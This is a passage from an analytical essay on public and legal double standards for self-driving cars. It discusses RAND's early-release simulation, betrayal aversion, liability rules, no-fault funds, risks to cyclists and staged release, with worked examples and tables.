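A developer can suffer from a competitor's crash even if it does everything well itself. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people judge all AI systems by what one of them does. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for late work, and the software disrupts the whole department. In the other, the assistant downloads ordinary software and nothing unusual happens. The malicious download lowered people's moral opinion of the assistant and of assistants of the same kind in general. The effect on opinions of the group was about the same for humans and chatbots.

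In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants answered questions about all AIs or all humans instead of assistants. A bad act by an AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but a bad act by a human no longer affected their opinion of humans. Participants judged Ezal itself less harshly when it was an AI, so they judged AIs more harshly only as a group.

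Part of that contrast may come from the size of the groups. Everyone knows hundreds of humans, so one dishonest human assistant barely changes their view of humanity, whereas many people know only a few AI systems. Comparing "all driverless cars" with "all taxi drivers" would be fairer. The assistant also did harm on purpose, while a crash is normally an accident. Manoli and colleagues describe work by Longoni and others on mistakes, which are closer to crashes. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, an AI's mistake in a government welfare program affected people's opinion of similar AIs more than a human's mistake affected their opinion of other humans.

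It is reasonable to generalize somewhat from a fault in one car to others that share its software, but the fault is much weaker evidence about a competitor's cars, which have different sensors and code. Real events suggest that people generalize only partly. Fear of self-driving cars rose after the fatal Uber crash, yet Waymo's ridership grew strongly in the period that included Cruise's suspension.

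If people blame the whole industry for one company's crash, each company has too little incentive to prevent crashes. Suppose a crash costs ten companies of equal size $10 million in lost rides, spread evenly. The company that caused it bears only $1 million of this loss, so it won't spend $2 million to prevent the crash, even though that would save the ten companies $10 million. Extra liability for the company at fault could partly correct this. A penalty that seems too harsh for one crash might then be closer to the right size for the industry as a whole.

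### The RAND simulation

Kalra had already calculated how many miles of driving it takes to prove automated vehicles safe. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, she and David Groves compared how many people would die on American roads if the vehicles went on sale early with how many would die if the public had to wait for better ones. They considered three thresholds for release: 10%, 75% and 90% safer than the average human driver.

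RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than today's drivers | 2035 | 2040, at launch |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

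According to the report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), in nearly all conditions, releasing the vehicles when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over 15 years than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over 30 years, earlier release saved more lives in all conditions, often more than half a million more. The report's abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that the number of deaths is comparable in the best case for waiting.

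### What drives the result

Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users of the simulation supply their own assumptions, including how quickly people will buy automated cars, how quickly those cars will improve, how much driving will grow, and how much ordinary cars will improve. The model then calculates the deaths that would follow.

A simplified version shows which assumptions matter most. The lives saved in a year are roughly

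(road deaths without the cars) × (share of driving they do) × (how much safer they are).

With 37,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that do 2% of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers save 74 lives a year, while cars that do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer save about 26,600. Almost all the benefit of early release therefore comes decades later, when the cars are common and much safer.

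The next table adds up those yearly savings to 2070, assuming that there would be 37,000 deaths a year without the cars. The cars' share of driving is assumed to grow in a straight line to 80%, taking 40 years after an early release and 30 years after a delayed one, as in RAND's two futures.

| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Released in 2020 at 10% safer, improving steadily to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
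| Released in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Released in 2020 at 10% safer, never improving | 90,000 |
| Released in 2025 at 90% safer | 800,000 |

The first two rows have nearly the same ratio as RAND's figures, which are higher mainly because people drive more in RAND's scenario. The third row shows that early release is much worse than waiting if the cars don't improve. In the fourth, developers need only five years of private testing to reach 90%, and waiting is slightly better because people adopt the better cars faster. So the case for early release depends on cars improving much faster when many are on the road. RAND considers rapid improvement without widespread use implausible.

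Public reaction could also reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt." If only early release carries that risk, RAND's two totals imply that early release still saves more lives on average unless it has more than a 47% chance of ending the industry for good before it saves anyone. A temporary halt would do less harm. Because the public may not accept cars that are only just better than people, Kalra and Groves concluded that a "middle ground" might save the most lives, and they didn't recommend release at exactly 10%.

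### Critics, and the record since

In Mozes's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), Russ Martin of the state highway safety association GHSA calls the analysis "deeply speculative" and points out that experts didn't agree on how to measure the cars' safety. Kalra accepted the second point, saying in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* that "no one yet knows" how to demonstrate that a car has reached a given level of safety. This is a serious problem for a 10% threshold, since a regulator that can't measure a 10% improvement might approve a car that is 10% worse.

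Martin also expected human-driven and automated cars to share the road for decades, but this is a weaker objection because RAND's futures already assume slow adoption. The injury researcher Christopher Morrison thought the statistics made sense but that people's tolerance for machine error would also matter. When the report came out, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. Readers can check the argument themselves, because its conclusions follow from assumptions they can change.

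Nine years later, the measured safety of the leading cars is far above the 10% threshold. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would also meet a 75% threshold, but not a 90% one, if injuries are the right measure and ordinary city streets are the right test. However, RAND's model counted deaths, and Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show how many deaths they prevent.

The record also weakens RAND's assumption that self-driving cars need widespread use to improve a great deal. Waymo reached this level with about 271 million driverless miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But it improved partly by putting a small number of cars on public roads early, so its experience doesn't support waiting for perfection in private either. It looks more like the middle ground that Kalra and Groves had in mind.

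Adoption of self-driving cars has been much slower than in RAND's early-release scenario, and delay now does the most harm here. If the cars prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries, moving 1% of American driving to them would save about 300 lives a year.

The 10% threshold still matters for newer companies without such a record. RAND compared a slightly better car with a human driver, but passengers in some cities can now choose a Waymo instead. A new car that is 10% safer than people would save lives when it replaces human drivers, but would lead to more deaths if it replaced Waymo's cars. It would also crash more often than Waymo's cars, and if people judge all driverless cars by the worst of them, those crashes would reduce trust in Waymo too.

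## Whether policy should correct the extra demand or respect it

A regulator can approve a self-driving car once it is slightly safer than human drivers, or make its developer wait until it is several times as safe. The choice depends partly on how much weight the public's wish for a large safety margin deserves. Delaying approval because of a mistaken wish would allow needless deaths, but the wish may reflect something that matters, and officials who ignored it would then be overruling the people they work for.

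### The case for correction

A broken leg hurts as much whether software or a person was driving. If equal injuries deserve equal weight, the better driver is the one that injures fewer people. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars that would cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers could take over a tenth of the driving. Keeping them off the road for five years, until their makers can promise 80% fewer, would lead to 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 additional deaths. RAND used similar reasoning in its simulation of American roads over decades. Nobody sues on behalf of those 1,000 people because nobody can tell who they are, whereas a person killed by a self-driving car can be identified.

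The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks betrayal aversion comes from a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives good answers but sometimes bad ones. The rule of punishing betrayal works well for security guards who steal, because it deters other guards, but punishment can't deter an airbag. Someone who applies the rule to an airbag, and picks the car with the 2% risk over the car with the 1.01% risk, nearly doubles their own chance of dying in a serious crash. Their choice might also encourage the manufacturer to sell the more dangerous airbag.

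It is harder to prove a moral judgment wrong than a sum. Sunstein assumes only that consequences count for something, which people who also care about rights and just deserts can accept. The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann assume even less. They suggested asking whether a judgment depends on something that the person who made it considers irrelevant. The larger awards for pain and suffering that Rachlinski and Wistrich found probably fail this test, since few judges would say that a man's neck hurts more because a computer was driving the vehicle that hit him. The larger share of fault may pass, because a judge could openly defend it by saying that engineers had more time than a driver to prevent the mistake.

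The choice between airbags also looks unstable. Koehler and Gershoff found that people were more likely to choose the safer product when they chose for someone else or saw a picture of the risks, although Sunstein had earlier expected people to choose the same way for friends and family as for themselves. The preference for the less safe airbag is a poor reason to accept more deaths, because a picture can change it.

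Woods makes a similar argument in *Robophobia* about cars and about machines in courts, hospitals and the armed forces. Woods thinks people ask whether a machine is risky when they should ask whether it is riskier than the alternative. Pilots once warned that computer controls would bring new dangers to flying. Woods writes that they were right, but that the gains in safety were far larger than those dangers.

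Woods also considers who could be harmed when people act on a preference. A patient who chooses a warm but less accurate human doctor mostly risks their own health, but someone who insists on driving because they distrust the software also endangers other road users. This makes it harder to defend a large safety margin as a matter of taste that officials should leave alone.

Woods would even allow some machines that are worse than people, if they will soon be much better. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes a year on the roads a new fleet uses. If the fleet has 120 a year for two years and 20 a year after that, it makes up for its 40 extra crashes by the middle of the third year. But a company can promise rapid improvement and fail to deliver it, and the people hurt in the first two years may never benefit from what the company learned.

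One of Woods's examples shows why people might want a safety margin before trusting a comparison. Tesla reported one crash for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous technology on, while the national average was one for every 492,000 miles. Woods concludes that the Teslas had about seven times fewer crashes. But people used the technology mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and a human was supervising it. The ratio therefore doesn't show how safe the software would be alone, or even how much it helped.

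Giving injuries equal weight is a good guide for officials who decide which cars to allow and how much to pay the injured, but it is little help in deciding whom to punish. Punishment depends on what the driver did, so the law punishes a drunk driver who kills someone more than a driver who kills someone by skidding on unseen ice.

### Whether betrayal aversion is reasonable

Koehler and Gershoff disagree with Sunstein about airbags, arguing that a comparison of deaths alone leaves out other harms. An airbag that kills a driver also leaves the driver's family and friends distrustful of carmakers and safety agencies, and makes people feel more vulnerable. Koehler and Gershoff defend accepting some loss of safety to avoid betrayal, but not an unlimited loss.

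Sunstein gives two answers to the argument that choosing the more dangerous car protects other people's trust. Buyers who chose it for that reason would have to be extraordinarily unselfish, since they would be risking their own lives. The argument is also circular, because an airbag that kills someone does extra damage to trust only among people who are already averse to betrayal.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks. Grief exists only because people are attached to one another, yet nobody concludes that a government should ignore it. Regulators also have to account for how people actually react. If a fatal airbag leads thousands of people to distrust every safety device, some of them may die as a result, even if their distrust is foolish. But the circularity does show that people have no reason to keep the attitude if they could easily lose it.

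Whether policy should respect the extra demand depends largely on how much harm a betrayal adds. A weight of 100 would mean that one death from an airbag does as much harm as 100 deaths from crashes, and Koehler and Gershoff give no estimate near this. A weight of 1.33, like the one from the trust games, is more plausible. Aimone and Houser also found that people behave more honestly when a partner might feel betrayed, which gives betrayal aversion some value that a single choice between two cars can't show.

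The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that people follow a rule against betrayal, because anesthesia sometimes kills patients, yet people don't refuse it as they refuse the airbag. Sunstein replied that Weirich had merely offered other rules of thumb. The anesthesia example is still useful because patients agree to the risk and can see what they get for it. If those are the reasons they accept it, officials could do more about the extra demand by addressing consent and benefits than by trying to reduce feelings of betrayal.

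### What a regulator can learn from blame

Public anger may also help investigators. Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that blaming an AI can show where the people and software around it failed, even though the AI itself can't be morally responsible. When people complain that they don't understand what a system did, its designers may have explained too little. When they complain that it overruled them, the organization using it may have given it too much authority. When they say a machine should never do such a thing, they are objecting to a breach of shared norms, for which several parties may be accountable.

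Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who have died allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Here, anger at the algorithm leads to useful questions about people, such as who knew the error rate and how closely the reviewers checked the tool's output.

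But blame is informative only if it changes with the failure. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's first case, the same flash of light caused the same mistake whoever was driving, so the machine's extra 9 points of fault don't help identify what went wrong. People can also overlook a real failure, as they seem to when a car hands over to its driver too late. Killoran and Park's opinion piece has no data on how often each kind of complaint leads to the right cause.

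Their argument works better for what people complain about than for how angry they are. When people object that Cruise's taxi moved off with a woman underneath it, they identify a specific fault that engineers can fix. Investigators can act on that complaint without adding anything to the damages.

Chu and colleagues leave open whether the extra blame they found is a prejudice. They suggest it could be reasonable skepticism about an unfamiliar technology, a fair demand that advanced machines do better than humans, who have biological limits, or useful pressure on developers to improve.

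Skepticism can justify keeping a car off the road, but not extra blame once the facts of a crash are known. Expecting more from machines is fair where they can do more. Missing a cyclist behind the car is less excusable for a system with sensors facing every direction than for a human driver. But greater ability can't explain the extra blame that Franklin's participants gave machines in novel situations, where humans have the advantage.

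Making companies pay for the harm they do is justified by the pressure it puts on them to improve. That pressure justifies charging them more than the harm only if they would otherwise pay too little, for example because competitors bear part of the losses when trust falls. GPT-4's agreement with the human participants doesn't help to show whether the extra demand is a prejudice or an insight, since a model trained on human writing can learn either just as easily.

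*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects to judging AI by its performance and argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe, however reliable it is. Taken literally, this standard would make every car and most medicines unsafe, and it gives no way to choose between two systems that both cause harm.

The paper's better argument comes from the history of car safety. Carmakers once treated safety as a matter of roads and drivers. Ralph Nader's book drew attention to the car's design, including the injuries people suffer when a crash throws them against the interior. Seat belts greatly reduce those injuries, and a carmaker could not justify leaving them out by pointing out that its cars were safer than horses. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safer than human drivers and still have a fault that its maker should have fixed.

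### Consent and shared faults

Pedestrians bear the risk from a driverless taxi without agreeing to it or getting a ride in return. Their lack of consent can't by itself justify a stricter standard for the machine, because they don't agree to the risk from human drivers either.

A better version of the argument appeals to fairness. Most adults drive, so they impose roughly equal risks on each other. A driverless taxi company endangers pedestrians, faces no danger from them, and keeps the fares. This is a good reason to make the company pay for all the harm it does, but a weaker reason to ban a car that lowers pedestrians' risk. Children and people who never drive already face risk from drivers without imposing a similar risk in return.

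According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), people trust one another partly because each has something to lose by breaking the rules, and trust in machines can't have the same basis. A careless driver can die, go to jail or pay a fine, but software has nothing at stake, so people can fairly ask for some other assurance. The paper concludes that moral and legal responsibility must remain with the people and organizations that develop and use AI. A company's risk of losing a lot of money partly substitutes for a driver's risk of dying.

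Shared software makes crashes less predictable as well as more alike. Suppose human drivers kill about 100 people in a city every year. A fleet that replaced them would kill 20 in a normal year, but each year it has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving a bad update and killing 420. Its long-run average is

(19 × 20 + 420)/20 = 40 deaths a year,

which is 60% fewer than with human drivers. But there is about a 60% chance that the first ten years pass without a bad update, and the fleet's record would then show 80% fewer deaths. Someone who wants a margin on top of a good record is being sensible if faults like this are possible. A margin is still a clumsy remedy, because the danger lies in sending the same update to every car at once.

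### Dividing the margin into parts

The extra safety people demand of machines may reflect a combination of doubt about the machine's true risk, a real difference in fault, a change in who gets hurt, and dislike of machine-caused harm in itself. Each of these reasons calls for a different policy response.

Doubt about a car's safety should shrink as data grow. The table shows how good a car's record has to be for a regulator to be 95% confident that the car causes no more injury crashes than human drivers do. The mileage is based on Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

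| Injury crashes expected with human drivers | Miles driven | Most the car can have | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 million | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.7 million | 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 27 million | 83 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 265 million | 947 | 5% |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, so chance variation now justifies a margin of only about 5% for injuries. Doubt about deaths is still reasonable, because Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to settle it. More miles won't remove every doubt, because a company might undercount its crashes or its next update might make its cars less safe.

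Any real difference in fault between a machine and a human driver depends on the particular crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research in which people thought an automated vehicle should stop after a collision, record it and call the police. A car that drives on deserves the same criticism as a hit-and-run driver. Meier and colleagues found that people blame whichever party breaks a norm, human or machine, so they can apply a single standard when the breach is clear. The part of the margin that reflects real fault supports larger payments or penalties from careless companies, but not a stricter standard for careful ones.

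The judges awarded more for the same injury when a machine caused it, which is the clearest evidence of a dislike of machine-caused harm. Koehler and Gershoff's argument that distrust does damage is a reason to give this dislike some weight. But Rachlinski and Wistrich think the bias may fade as people get used to the technology. Dutch respondents also gave less extra weight to technical failures when they expected more deaths from automated vehicles. A permanent legal standard based on today's dislike could remain in force after the dislike has faded.

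### When deaths fall but some people face more risk

The remaining part of the margin concerns a change in who gets hurt. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 road deaths a year. Machines take over the driving and cut the total to 60, but they are bad at predicting what cyclists will do. The developer could make them slow down near bicycles, but trips would then take longer and more people would keep driving themselves.

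| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Machines | Machines that slow down near bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 25 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 66 |

If 50,000 people cycle, the faster machines raise each cyclist's yearly risk of dying on a bicycle from 300 to 500 in a million. Cyclists also travel by car and on foot, and those trips become safer. But if they make as many of those trips as everyone else, their risk from them falls by only 50 in a million, so their total risk still rises by 150 in a million.

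Pedestrians as a group have little to complain about, unlike cyclists, who have a strong complaint. Machines make different mistakes from human drivers, so some of the 15 pedestrians they kill would have lived if humans had been driving. But every pedestrian's risk has fallen by two-fifths, and nobody could have known beforehand who would be killed.

Someone who counts all deaths equally would choose the faster machines. They kill 11 more cyclists than the slower ones but 17 fewer other people, so someone would prefer the slower machines only if they gave a cyclist's death more than about 1.5 times the usual weight. Keeping human drivers instead of the faster machines would save 10 cyclists but lead to 50 more deaths among other people, so someone would prefer human drivers only if they gave a cyclist's death more than five times the usual weight. Concern for cyclists is therefore a much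 better reason to change how the machines drive than to ban them.

Woods grants that an unequal distribution of harm could outweigh a fall in total deaths, especially if the people made worse off have suffered from past experiments with new technology. The draft British principles reflect the same concern. A large overall improvement in safety would not resolve it. Machines five times as safe as human drivers, causing 20 deaths a year instead of 100, could still kill more cyclists than before if 18 of the 20 people killed were cyclists.

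### What each policy could change

| Policy | Part of the margin it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging fleets by crash statistics | Doubt, and changes in who is harmed if the figures cover each group | Good for measuring injuries, poor for changing people's minds |
| No-fault compensation funds | Dislike, by separating payment from blame | Experience with vaccines and ordinary accidents, none with driverless cars |
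| Instructions to juries | Difference in fault, and dislike | Facts about a case can change verdicts, but legal rules seldom do |
| Liability for deployers | Difference in fault | Mixed evidence on safety and innovation |
| Independent publication of safety data | Doubt | Distrust goes with larger demands, but nobody has tested the remedy |
| Staged release | Doubt, shared faults and changes in who is harmed | Waymo's record fits, without a comparison |

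A regulator who judges fleets by crash statistics doesn't have to react to every alarming video. The regulator has to count cyclists and pedestrians separately, though, or the statistics could hide a problem like the one in the invented city. Crash statistics are less useful for persuading people. Judges who read that accident rates were similar still put more fault on the machine, and survey respondents still demanded almost as much safety from machines after learning that most people overrate their own driving.

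Woods suggests that news reports about a self-driving crash should also give the number of crashes human drivers caused over the same period. This would be easy and fair, but Woods cites no test of it. The wording of such figures might matter too. Sunstein predicted that people would punish a company more for knowing that its product will kill ten of its ten million customers than for knowing that it carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, although the risks are equal. He had no data, but if he is right, a company that forecasts the number of deaths will look worse than one that gives the same risk as a probability.

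Woods also suggests, more boldly, that licensing offices could treat robot drivers as the default and make humans apply for a special license. Designers could also give machines more human features, which tends to make people accept them. Changing the default would put the burden of proof on the doubters, which is reasonable for a fleet with a long record but reckless for a new one. Human features could reduce dislike, but they might also reduce justified doubts, and they don't make the machines safer.

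A no-fault fund pays injured people without asking who was to blame. Since the late 1980s, Americans injured by childhood vaccines have generally had to apply to a federal fund paid for by a tax on each dose. Manufacturers kept making the vaccines, though it is hard to say how many would have stopped without the fund. New Zealand's public scheme covers almost every kind of accidental injury, including those from car crashes.

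For automated vehicles, a fund would keep dislike of machines from increasing a payment. But if every company paid the same fee per mile, a company with dangerous cars would pay no more than one with safe cars. Charging each company according to the injuries its cars cause would fix that. A fund that covered only machine-caused crashes would make compensation easier to claim for those victims than for people with the same injuries caused by human drivers, which conflicts with the principle of equal weight. And if the fund paid without investigating crashes, it would lose the information that Killoran and Park hope to get from blame.

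Jury instructions seem to work when they concern facts. Mock jurors became more lenient toward a radiologist after learning how often the AI missed things. In one of Avery's bail experiments, people assigned less of the fault to the judge after reading that handing a decision from a machine to a person sets that person up to fail. Instructions about legal rules have much less effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that telling mock jurors about liability cutoffs rarely changed their findings of fault.

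Explaining the effects of a penalty may not help much either. Sunstein describes an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov on harm from vaccines and birth control pills. Some participants were told that a higher penalty would make the company try harder to make safer products. Others were told that the company would probably stop making the product, leaving less safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich also doubt that a company could win leniency by arguing that its technology avoids human error, because earlier research suggests that judges seldom excuse defendants on the grounds that they took cost-effective precautions.

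When a company has already accepted liability, as in the second taxi case, whoever sets the award for pain and suffering doesn't need to know whether a person or a computer was driving. Courts could leave that detail out, which would be simpler than instructing jurors and would remove the detail's influence on the award, except in crashes that jurors have already seen on the news.

Holding deployers, the companies that put a system into use, liable for harm gives someone with money a reason to prevent it. This fits the view in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that responsibility should stay with people and organizations. Killoran and Park note that the law already has suitable categories: product liability for developers, negligence for the institutions that deploy a system, and contributory negligence for its users. Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, developers and deployers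 share fault in certain discrimination cases according to how much each contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that an injured person can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. In the leaked manuscript case, one participant ended up assigning 25% of the fault to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. If the author lost $100,000 and the editor had no money, the author would get $30,000 if each defendant paid only its own share, and $75,000 under the proposal. The rule wouldn't make up for the $15,000 that the author lost when this participant moved blame from the AI to her. It could also make a company that was only slightly careless pay for nearly everything, which might discourage useful products as well as carelessly made ones.

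Independently published safety data addresses the doubts of people who suspect companies of exaggerating. IIHS and Waymo chose different measures and reported different reductions. Both figures may be right, but people who see only the measure the company chose have reason to be wary. A regulator could go further than IIHS by requiring companies to hand over the records behind their crash reports and checking a sample.

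More openness could also backfire. Woods cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were willing to trust an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. A detailed public list of crashes could reduce trust in the same way. Publishing it is still right, because people can't form a reasonable view of the risk without it, but their demand for extra safety may fall more slowly than the evidence justifies.

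Staged release limits the harm a new fleet can do while its safety is most uncertain. Suppose a fleet may at first drive only 2.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 10 injury crashes, and may expand only if it has no more than four injury crashes. A fleet 50% more dangerous than human drivers would have about 15, and its chance of passing would be less than one in a thousand. The trial would cause about five more injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If the same cars did 1% of American driving for a year before anyone noticed the danger, they would cause about 60,000 extra injury crashes at the same rates.

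The test often fails moderately good cars. A car with 80% fewer crashes would pass about 95% of the time, but one with 50% fewer would pass only 44% of the time, even though it would save lives. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting a car that narrowly fails drive more miles at the same scale instead of rejecting it.

Waymo expanded gradually, with a strong injury record and some faults found along the way, which is consistent with staging working. No comparable company released its cars everywhere at once, so the record can't show how much the staging helped. Stages based on fleet size also do little to limit the harm from a bad update years later. To limit that harm, a company has to send each new version to a small part of its fleet first and wait before updating the rest.
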